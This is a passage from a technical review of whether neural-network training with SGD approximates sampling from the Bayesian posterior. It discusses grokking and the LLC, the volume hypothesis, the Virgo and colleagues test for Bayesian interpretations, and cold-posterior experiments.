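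The researchers trained 100 networks with $p = 53$ and 1,024 hidden units, and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. The LLC rose to a peak while the networks were memorizing, then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed and training accuracy barely changed. At equal loss, the posterior would favor this decrease. In the toy model, by contrast, the LLC rose in steps.

The dataset is fixed, so this cannot be a Bayesian transition caused by additional data. The paper explicitly distinguishes sample size from training time. On its account, the generalizing solution has the larger posterior mass from the start, and training dynamics determine when the network reaches it. The delay would then be a slow approach to equilibrium, as in runs that have yet to cross a ridge.

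The paper also derives formulas for the LLC, but these do not by themselves show that the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, as the account requires. With the settings above, the formula for a memorizing solution gives at most $\frac{1}{2}pK = 27{,}136$, where $K$ is the number of hidden units. The formula for a generalizing solution gives about three times as much, $\frac{1}{2}K(3p-1) = 80{,}896$. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first formula holds the hidden layer's weights fixed, omitting their contribution. The second is a reference value for a solution that uses all the hidden units independently, and it falls in proportion if the network effectively uses fewer. The evidence that the LLC is lower after grokking therefore comes from the estimates.

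Gradient noise is also not the only possible cause of a falling LLC. The networks were trained with weight decay, which keeps acting after the training loss has become small. Plain gradient descent on the penalized loss could lower the LLC by moving a network from a solution with large weights to one with smaller weights. The paper attributes part of the late simplification to weight decay. After generalization was complete, the LLC kept falling while the sum of the curvatures rose again. A preference for low curvature alone would not produce both changes, so the LLC measures something that ordinary sharpness does not.

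### Comparing finished networks at each data size

Training a new network for each amount of data and comparing the trained networks with the posterior also avoids the mismatch between the two clocks. *Phase Transitions in Attention* does this for a single attention layer that has to copy the preceding item of a sequence. The researchers derive the posterior over attention patterns and reduce it to two numbers, which measure how evenly the layer attends to the whole sequence and how strongly it attends to the preceding position.

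With softmax attention, the standard kind, the posterior has two competing peaks. The researchers calculate that the higher peak switches from even attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. Networks sampled with SGLD switched at that point, and so did networks trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. The calculation also predicted how the switching point changes with sequence length and vocabulary size.

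Of the network experiments described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that training ends where the posterior's mass lies. However, it concerns only the posterior's peak, not its spread. In the limit the researchers use, the posterior concentrates on a single attention pattern, and finding that pattern corresponds to gradient descent with weight decay, so the agreement does not require Adam's noise to act as a sampler. The curves also describe separate networks, each trained to the end on its own dataset, so they do not show that a single run goes through the same stages.

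With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the posterior's highest peak. With linear attention, a simplified kind that theorists often study, some runs could end at a lower peak, and the researchers reported only the runs that reached the highest one. This selection is reasonable for testing a theory of the peak, but it leaves out how often training ends at each solution.

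## Whether training finds functions in proportion to their posterior probability

Claim (b) is that independent training runs end on each function in proportion to its posterior probability. Even if we know that training reaches the posterior's highest peak, we still don't know how often it ends elsewhere. The claim requires neither gradient noise nor a stationary distribution. A run's result must depend on its initial weights, because their distribution serves as the prior, and a run that reached equilibrium would lose this dependence.

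### Two probabilities for one function

Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network with random initial weights computes the function $f$, and let $S$ be a training set with correct labels. Mingard and colleagues define the posterior probability of a function that fits all of $S$ as

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that make a mistake on $S$ get probability zero. One could sample from this posterior by drawing random weights again and again and keeping only the networks that fit. Among functions that fit, the posterior differs only because the prior does.

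The other probability, $P_{SGD}(f\mid S)$, is the share of training runs that end on $f$. Each run starts from fresh random weights and stops after the first epoch (pass through the data) in which the network classifies every training example correctly.

In a linear model the two probabilities can be exactly equal. Suppose the prediction is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, both weights start as independent standard normal variables, and the only training example has inputs $(1,1)$ and target 2. Every solution satisfies $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The gradient always points along $(1,1)$, so gradient descent changes the sum of the weights but not their difference. After training, the difference still has its initial distribution, a Gaussian with variance 2. The difference has the same distribution when the prior is conditioned on $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, because the sum and the difference are independent. Full-batch gradient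 descent therefore draws an exact posterior sample, and all the randomness comes from the starting point. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Matthews and colleagues that establishes this for linear regression in general.

Nonlinear models have no such guarantee, as the earlier example of a gentle and a sharp valley showed. The same mismatch arises when a single parameter starts uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and the loss has a ridge at 0.5. If the zero-loss valley floor has length 0.1 on the left and 0.01 on the right, half the runs end on each floor, although the posterior odds favor the left floor ten to one. Claim (b) holds only if the set of starting points that lead to a function is proportional in size to the set of parameter values that compute it.

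Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic reason to expect the probability that training finds a function to roughly match the function's posterior probability. The volumes of different functions in parameter space vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so training probably reaches a function with an enormously larger volume from more starting points. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, where a search tends to reach common structures first, long before any equilibrium. The argument supports a correlation between the two probabilities but doesn't imply that they are proportional.

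### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues made functions countable by using two-class problems and identifying each function with its labels on a small test set. With 100 test images, $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible functions agree on the training data.

Their main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They trained a million copies with SGD to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that describes random networks exactly when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. They could not estimate it by drawing random weights, because almost no random network would fit 10,000 images.

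The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability in each sample, and the two samples' probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process.

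Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations, some weaker, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and a small network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. The correlation became stronger as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Adding max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the best function under both training and the posterior.

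They also compared both distributions with the theoretical limit of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. The functions found in this limit covered only 77.5 percent of the Gaussian process's probability and 65.8 percent of SGD's. Its average error of 1.69 percent was between those of the other two, but it missed many functions that were fairly probable under both.

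Batch size and learning rate do not appear in the posterior, yet they affected the results. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average test error was 1.13 percent for batches of 32, 2.20 percent for 128 and 2.67 percent for 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14 percent, and the probabilities of the leading functions then closely matched those for batches of 128. This trade-off would be expected if learning rate divided by batch size sets a temperature. But with squared-error loss, larger batches gave better generalization. Adam and Adagrad gave nearly the same distribution as each other, as did RMSProp and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

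Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order effects. They argue that the prior explains why networks with more parameters than examples generalize at all, and that tuning explains the remaining improvements. Calling the differences second-order is reasonable on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude, but few practitioners would call a change in error from 2.67 to 1.13 percent minor.

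### How much the correlation establishes

The Gaussian process is an approximation, and with squared-error loss it computes something slightly different from $P_B$. It conditions on outputs close to the targets $-1$ and $1$, while the definition of $P_B$ requires only that each output have the right sign. It therefore favors functions that fit the training examples with a margin, as does training on squared error. With cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues used the right-sign condition, but this required a further approximation, and the agreement was looser.

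The small test set also means that the 913 functions provide far fewer than 913 separate confirmations of claim (b). Mingard and colleagues observed that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one factor per image. Suppose that SGD and the posterior both misclassify one image 30 percent of the time, another 10 percent of the time, and the rest never. Four functions then appear, with probabilities of 63, 27, 7 and 3 percent, and SGD and the posterior agree on all four probabilities because they agree on the two error rates. A plot of 913 functions can likewise reflect the error rates on a few dozen difficult images. The experiment does show that the same images are difficult for both SGD and the posterior, to a similar degree.

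A larger test set would be a stricter test, because small disagreements about single images multiply. If a function's two probabilities differ by a factor of two on 100 images, and the disagreement accumulates at the same rate, they differ by a factor of about $10^{30}$ on 10,000, though their logarithms could still correlate well. Mingard and colleagues note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed, so direct counting is impossible for large test sets.

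The agreement also depends on the data. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels, the average error was 13.4 percent for the trained networks and 5.8 percent for the Gaussian process. The functions that appeared in both samples still covered 99.3 percent of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. They attribute this mismatch to the posterior favoring particular functions less strongly. When no small group of functions dominates, other influences on training have more effect.

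### Why random networks favor simple functions

If the posterior does guide training, the preference for simple functions must already be present in $P(f)$. Mingard and colleagues refer to a bound derived from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. The bound prevents complicated functions from having a high probability but does not force simple ones to have one. Even a prior that gave all functions the same tiny probability would satisfy it.

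Evidence that real networks are biased therefore has to come from the networks themselves. Mingard and colleagues had earlier proved that, for a single artificial neuron without a bias term, the number of inputs assigned to a given class is equally likely to take any possible value. Far fewer labelings put nearly all inputs in one class than split them evenly, so each lopsided labeling is far more probable than a typical even one.

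The group's later paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), measures the simplicity bias in larger networks. It finds that the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with estimates of the function's complexity, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). The 2025 paper also tests networks moved toward a "chaotic" regime, which the earlier work describes for activations such as tanh when the initial weights have a large variance. In these networks, the simplicity bias is weaker and generalization is worse. This links generalization to the prior, although larger initial weights also change how gradient descent proceeds.

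A recent theorem removes the optimizer altogether. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network with ReLU activations, width $W$ and depth $D$, whose weights they draw uniformly from all bounded settings that fit $n$ training examples. Suppose that a much smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, could also explain the data. They prove that the large network's error rate on new inputs is then at most of order

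$$\frac{wd\,WD}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors and factors for the input and output dimensions. With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the network has about ten million parameters.

The proof embeds the small network in the large one. The small network's own connections must stay close to particular values, and connections that would interfere with it must stay near zero. This restricts roughly $wWD$ weights, while the remaining weights, about $W^2D$ of them, can vary freely. A function that a small network can compute therefore occupies a large volume of the large network's parameter space.

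Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is corrupted, and depth grows suitably with the data, the error is of order $W\epsilon$. For a network of width 1,000, this result is uninformative when more than one label in a thousand is wrong. The theorem also does not show whether SGD finds the typical fitting networks described by the theorem.

### Guessing parameters instead of training them

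On very small problems, researchers can sample the posterior directly by guessing weights until a network fits the training data. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) compared SGD with this "guess-and-check" procedure and other gradient-free methods, and concluded that generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalize well take up more of the parameter space than solutions that do not. Unlike claim (b), this hypothesis does not require the probabilities to match, only that typical solutions generalize well.

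Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found a problem with SGD's initialization. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every initial weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stalls with the decision boundary close to the examples.

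Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 examples to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy, compared with 82.8 percent for guessing. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while guessing did no better than before.

This result bears on claim (b) because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive constant does not change which class these networks predict. Both initializations therefore give the same prior over functions, up to the shape of the distribution within each layer, and so the same posterior. The distribution of SGD's endpoints changed greatly between the two, so it cannot have matched the posterior in both cases. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the data perfectly. Further training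 improved almost all of them, which suggests that the better solutions occupy a small part of the volume.

The stopping rule may explain some of the contrast with Mingard and colleagues, who usually stopped after the first epoch with no training errors. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 epochs, which gave SGD time to widen the margin between the examples and the decision boundary. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because properly initialized networks had margins comparable to those of guessed networks after one epoch, and still classified new images more accurately at equal margins. Mingard and colleagues also found that the correlation persisted after 64 extra epochs of training with Adagrad.

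To separate the effects of the optimizer from those of the architecture, Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalized better after SGD but not after guessing, and the probability of guessing a network that fit the training data stayed the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalized worse after guessing, and worse or no better after SGD, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Their experiments used at most 32 training examples, and they do not claim that depth does harm when data are plentiful.

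The optimizer could influence which functions training finds through something other than gradient noise. Peleg and Hein cite *Stochastic training is not necessary for generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022), which reports that full-batch gradient descent performs comparably to SGD once explicit regularization is added. The regularization may reproduce some of the noise's effects, but the result shows that minibatch sampling is not necessary for finding simple functions. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports a broader but less demanding comparison, in which a deep image network was trained with eleven gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. The network generalized far better than a linear model under every method, but the methods could easily still differ from one another in ways that matter for claim (b).

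### Larger training sets

Guessing parameter settings becomes impractical as data accumulate, but physicists have methods for measuring very small volumes of parameter space. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that separates points on spirals. Among the settings that fit the training data, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better. Pakman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that extended the approach to many classification and regression models. The typical low-loss network often generalized at least as well as one carefully trained with SGD, though in one example its advantage disappeared in wide networks.

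Pakman and colleagues suspected that these results conflict with those of Peleg and Hein because the training sets differed in size. To test this, they used networks whose weights can only be $-1$ or $1$ and counted the weight settings that give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and is less likely to move to combinations it has already visited often. They calculated how many settings each combination contains from how much the algorithm had to lower this likelihood to visit all combinations equally often. Some of these counts took more than 600 hours.

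The test accuracies for the smallest of their three networks were as follows. "Random" means the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | SGD | Full-batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
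| | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

SGD's lead was much smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on both datasets. Most of the change came before 300 images, and between 300 and 600 the lead grew slightly in three of the six cases. Full-batch training did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so gradient noise does not explain why trained networks beat random ones here. (Both versions used Adam and a special method for two-valued weights.)

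Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. However, a lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100 percent, and the ratio of error rates did not shrink consistently. With 30 images of digits, the random version of the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors as the full-batch version, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. For the other two networks, the ratio also rose on the digits and fell on the clothing. The results are therefore better evidence of a shrinking gap in accuracy than of convergence to the posterior.

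Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used ordinary weights and full datasets to study why training on a few images never produces the excellent networks that training on many images does, even though those networks also fit the few. Their results on handwritten digits and small photographs agreed with the volume hypothesis. When they measured volume using the loss on the small dataset, the network trained on that dataset had a much larger volume around it than networks trained on more data. Adding data shrank almost all the volumes, but those of the poorly generalizing solutions shrank faster.

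The pattern failed for a spiral-shaped classification problem and for modular arithmetic, where training found poorer solutions with smaller volumes than the better ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the poorer solutions may be far more numerous, so that their total volume is still larger. This is possible, and the posterior does depend on total volume, so measuring the volume around single solutions can neither confirm nor refute claim (b).

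### Three versions of the volume hypothesis

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose describe a strong volume hypothesis, which holds that training samples parameters from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks, because reaching equilibrium would take unrealistically long and because SGD samples parameters from the wrong distribution within a valley.

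Gradient descent without noise on a quadratic loss illustrates the second reason. After time $t$, it has multiplied the spread of the runs along a direction of curvature $a$ by $e^{-at}$. If the runs start equally spread in two directions with curvatures 1 and 10, then at $t = 1$ their spread in the flatter direction is about 8,100 times their spread in the steeper one. In the posterior with a flat prior, the ratio is only about 3.2.

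*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) provides experimental evidence against the strong version. It compares networks sampled according to volume with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, after both had learned a modular arithmetic task. When the networks then memorized noisy data, the sampled ones kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task and the trained ones about 75 percent. The weight matrices of the sampled networks also had a higher effective rank, both before and after this memorization. Training thus found atypical parameters for a function that both kinds of network computed. This contradicts a claim about parameters but not claim (b), which is only about functions.

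Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis, more plausible. The hypothesis is that the share of runs ending in each low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the region's neighborhood. It doesn't cover how runs are distributed inside a valley. Scherlis and Belrose take the neighborhood to be a region of uniformly low loss around the solution, so the hypothesis could fail, as it does in the example with two valley floors. If the neighborhood instead contained every starting point from which training leads to the region, the hypothesis would be true by definition for noise-free gradient descent.

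Their third version asks for less than proportionality. For two low-loss regions $A$ and $B$, the odds after training are

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(A)}{P_{\text{train}}(B)} = \log\frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} + \log\frac{r(A)}{r(B)},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability under the initial weights and $r$ is the factor by which training has raised the average density in a region. This equation is always true. The hypothesis is that the volume term outweighs the density term. In the example with two valley floors, training raises the density fivefold on the long floor and fiftyfold on the short one, so the terms cancel. In a large network, where volumes can differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, the density term would have to be equally extreme to cancel them.

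Scherlis and Belrose estimated such volumes for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. The neighborhood consists of parameters whose predictions stay within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the trained model's, along straight lines from its weights. They put the probability that random initial weights land there at about

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^8}},$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. This amounts to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one.

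The true probability may be much higher. The method measures how far one can move in random directions before the predictions change too much, and random directions nearly always miss the longest axes of the neighborhood. For an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with half its axes of length 1 and half of length 10, a typical random direction would give a volume about 350,000 orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, but they do not know how close the result is to the true value.

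Even an exact figure would not test claim (b), because the posterior probability also depends on the volumes of all the other functions that fit the data. Comparing networks is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an added penalty for doing well on held-out images. The second network generalized worse and ended with a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, although its volume had been larger for much of training. They suggest testing claim (b) more directly by estimating the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behavior. That volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behavior, so it could be compared with the posterior without counting millions of runs.

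## What it takes for training to count as Bayesian inference

Even if independent runs ended on every function exactly as often as the posterior says, a single trained network might contain no trace of uncertainty. "Approximately Bayesian" can mean that a learning procedure meets any of four conditions:

- Output condition: the parameters or functions that training produces follow the posterior distribution.
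- Response condition: when someone changes the prior or the data, the distribution of outputs changes as Bayes' rule says.
- Representation condition: the system contains a record of its own uncertainty, such as the mean and width of a distribution.
- Averaging condition: the system's predictions average over that uncertainty.

A program can estimate a coin's bias by counting heads and tails and computing the posterior. It responds correctly to new data, represents its uncertainty and can average over it, but it never draws a sample.

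Constant-rate SGD can meet the output condition without meeting the response condition. In the earlier two-direction example with uniform noise, a learning rate of 0.02 matched the posterior for 1,000 training examples. With 2,000 examples of the same kind, the posterior variances are half as large. SGD's variances do not depend on the number of examples, so they stay the same until someone applies the tuning formula and halves the learning rate. That person is then doing part of the Bayesian updating.

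A training run produces one parameter vector, which is at most a single draw from a posterior. One draw does not reveal the distribution it came from. The number 0.3, for example, could come from a wide distribution around 0 or a narrow one around 0.3. A classifier's output probabilities do not reveal it either, because they express uncertainty about the label given the parameters, not about the parameters themselves. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found test images for which successive posterior samples gave the correct label a probability near 1 and then near 0. Because each sampled network was confident, the uncertainty was visible only when the samples were compared.

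### When a process can be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) turns the representation condition into a mathematical test. Its "machine" has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. An interpretation adds a map $\psi$ and a model $\phi(s \mid h)$. The map assigns to each state $y$ a probability distribution over hypotheses $h$, which serves as the machine's belief. The model gives the probability of each input $s$ under each hypothesis.

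The interpretation is consistent if beliefs change by Bayes' rule. In the discrete case with fixed hypotheses, this means that whenever the machine can move from $y$ to $y'$ on receiving $s$,

$$\psi(h \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid h) = \psi(s \mid y)\,\psi(h \mid y'),$$

where $\psi(s \mid y)$ is the probability of the input averaged over the old belief. The equation involves only which transitions are possible, and not how probable they are. The beliefs need not be true either, since the test never refers to the real source of the inputs.

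If every state can follow every other state on any input, the equation forces all states to have the same belief. This rules out SGLD when it is treated as a machine whose state is the parameter vector and whose inputs are minibatches, because its injected noise can move any parameter vector to any other. Virgo and colleagues prove the result for discrete machines, but the same reasoning applies to continuous parameters, apart from exceptions of probability zero. An algorithm can therefore sample the posterior correctly, with the uncertainty captured by the states it visits over time, even though no single state represents a belief about the hypotheses.

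Ordinary SGD can pass the test in a simple case. Suppose that it estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known variance $\sigma^2$, using the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, one new example per step, and a learning rate of $1/(k+t)$ at step $t$. After $n$ examples,

$$\theta_n = \frac{k\,\theta_0 + x_1 + \dots + x_n}{k+n}.$$

This is exactly the posterior mean for a Gaussian prior with mean $\theta_0$ and variance $\sigma^2/k$. The posterior variance is $\sigma^2/(k+n)$, which we can calculate from the step counter. The parameter and the counter together therefore represent a full posterior, although most people would say the procedure converges to a point.

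Ten passes through the data still have a consistent Bayesian interpretation, but the result no longer matches the true posterior. Each repetition counts as a new observation, so the variance ends up about ten times too small. A constant learning rate of 0.1 also has a consistent interpretation, as tracking a mean that drifts randomly. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the belief always has variance 0.11, and the assumed drift has variance 0.011 per step. This assumption is wrong for a fixed dataset, because the mean does not drift.

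One machine can also have several interpretations. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that stores only the difference between the counts of two possible observations, such as heads and tails. One can interpret it as inferring whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.75 or 0.25. If the two probabilities start out equally likely, a lead of two heads means 90 percent confidence in 0.75. If the candidates are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the same state means 99 percent confidence in 0.9. The machine's dynamics cannot determine which interpretation is right, though its designer's purpose might.

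Any system that records every observation, such as a disk, also passes the test. It has a consistent interpretation under any prior and any model, because one can assign each record the posterior that it implies. Consistency is necessary for exact Bayesian reasoning, but it does not show that the system uses its beliefs. The definition also covers only exact inference, and Virgo and colleagues leave approximate inference to later work.

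### As-if explanations

Virgo and colleagues compare their approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On Dennett's view, we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. We can treat a chess program this way, whatever its circuits look like. Treating the disk this way adds nothing, because describing it as a recorder already predicts everything it does.

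An as-if Bayesian explanation of learning uses Bayes' rule to predict a system's outputs, but does not require the system to store or compute probabilities. The claim that independent training runs end on functions in proportion to their posterior probability is an explanation of this kind, so the absence of a stored posterior is not evidence against it.

The response condition is the better test of an as-if explanation, because a match on one dataset may be a coincidence. The match that Mingard and colleagues found largely broke down when they randomized some of the training labels. An as-if explanation that works on clean labels therefore needs to be restricted to clean labels or accompanied by a reason for the failure. Even a successful explanation would not show how training produces the posterior, since gradient descent in a linear model and random guessing can produce the same posterior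 in entirely different ways.

### Where the prior sits

For a long run at a constant learning rate, the weight decay determines the prior. Without weight decay, the prior is a uniform measure over the parameters. For many shorter runs, the prior is the distribution of the initial weights.

Using both priors at once can stop training from sampling the posterior. In the earlier linear example, all solutions satisfied $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, and gradient descent drew an exact posterior sample because it preserved the initial difference between the weights. Weight decay, added to express the Gaussian prior, shrinks this difference to zero. Every run then approaches the same point, near $(1,1)$, which is the posterior's peak.

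A uniform prior over weights also favors some functions over others. If $u$ and $w$ are independent and uniform between $-1$ and $1$, their product lies within 0.1 of zero 33 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if the product itself were uniform over that range. The network's architecture therefore helps determine the prior over functions. Izmailov and colleagues tried three families of weight priors on film reviews and obtained accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 percent. They conclude that architecture matters more than the details of the weight prior.

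Raising the temperature at a fixed weight decay widens the implied prior, as in the derivation by Helias and colleagues. In the model from *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), a higher temperature also increases the posterior's assumed label noise, which has variance $T/2$.

In a large network, a posterior draw can look very different from the weights that minimize the penalized loss. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear network whose output is $\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}\,x$. The penalty is smallest when the two weights of each hidden unit have equal size. But with 100 units, a prior variance of 1 and a best slope of 1, the posterior correlation between those weights is only about 0.01, and each weight's posterior distribution is close to its prior. Kobialka and colleagues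 call this prior conformity and find related behaviour in networks with ReLU activations. A close match between a trained weight's distribution and the prior would therefore be weak evidence of how well the network has learned.

SGD might benefit from its initialization in a way that sampling erases. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* by training a network with SGD, running a sampler for 500 epochs, and then returning to SGD. The network regained the accuracy of ordinary SGD, so the sampler had not destroyed whatever advantage the initialization gave. However, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the network's weights still depended on their initial values.

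### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues also questioned whether the posterior is a good target. They used an improved variant of SGLD to sample the weights of ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single SGD network. The predictions improved greatly at temperatures below 0.1 and still beat SGD at 0.0001. For a text classifier trained on film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2.

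At a temperature of 0.1, every example counts as if it appeared ten times. If the model, the prior and the inference are all correct, no such adjustment should improve predictions on average.

Wenzel and colleagues looked for a fault in each. Small networks on data simulated from the prior predicted best at temperature 1, as expected, and the sampler's results agreed with those of a more exact method. Changing the batch size or the variance of the prior did not remove the effect. However, a typical random network drawn from the prior assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. This looks like a defect here, although it is an extreme form of the preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues credit for good generalization.

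Izmailov and colleagues reached a different conclusion using full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC simulates a particle moving over a landscape defined by the posterior. Their gradients used the whole dataset, so they had no minibatch noise. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD. Separate runs agreed on most predictions but differed in some weights, so the samples are a better reference for the network's predictions than for its weights.

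With HMC, the text classifier performed best at temperature 1. Izmailov and colleagues also reran Wenzel and colleagues' image recognition code and found that the advantage of lower temperatures disappeared without data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips the training images. Augmentation gives the network more varied images than the likelihood accounts for, so a lower temperature may partly correct this undercount.

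Augmentation is a major cause of the effect, but it may not be the only one. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) finds that the effect nearly disappears in practice without augmentation, including in all of Wenzel and colleagues' examples. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with augmentation alone, with the prior alone, and with curation alone (selecting examples with unusually clear labels).

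Recent work mostly treats the cold posterior effect as a product of modelling choices. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of it to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and do not think the posterior is the wrong target. *Priors Matter* (2025) nevertheless finds that lower temperatures improve performance in reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with very little data. It also cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample.

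A low temperature can also compensate for a poor approximation of the posterior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, study linear networks with one hidden layer of width $M$, approximating the posterior by a Gaussian that treats the units as independent. As $M$ grows, the best such approximation approaches the prior regardless of the data. Lowering the temperature of the likelihood alone can restore the correct mean prediction if the temperature falls like $1/\sqrt{M}$, or the correct variance if it falls like $1/M$, but no schedule of this form restores both. If cooling such an approximation improves predictions, that is therefore weak evidence against the exact posterior.

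### How close SGD's predictions come to the posterior's

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC's averaged predictions on CIFAR-10 as a reference for methods that need less compute. "Agreement" is the share of test images on which a method's top predicted class matches HMC's. "Distance" is the average total variation between the method's predicted probabilities and HMC's, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones. The figures for HMC compare one run with the other two.

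| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Distance | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

A single SGD network would differ from HMC's average over hundreds of samples even if it were a posterior draw, so that gap does not show that SGD fails to draw from the posterior. The ensemble is more informative, because if its members were posterior draws, their average should be close to HMC's, allowing for the smaller number of samples. The ensemble's average is noticeably further from HMC's than HMC's runs are from each other, but SGLD, which Welling and Teh designed as a sampler, is hardly closer.

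Accuracy is a poor guide to how Bayesian a method is. HMC predicted best on clean images, but on corrupted ones it did no better than a single SGD network and much worse than the ensemble. Lowering the temperature made HMC's predictions more robust.

By 2026, sampling had become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer report that it takes about as long as the initial optimization if the sampler starts from a trained network. For a network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, sampling gave better probabilities than an ensemble and slightly higher accuracy (91 percent compared with 90). For a fine-tuned language model, sampling was better than SGD at detecting unfamiliar inputs but had a higher loss on English text. In this workflow, SGD finds a region of parameter space and a separate sampler explores it. The separate sampler would be unnecessary if SGD's own path already gave good posterior samples.

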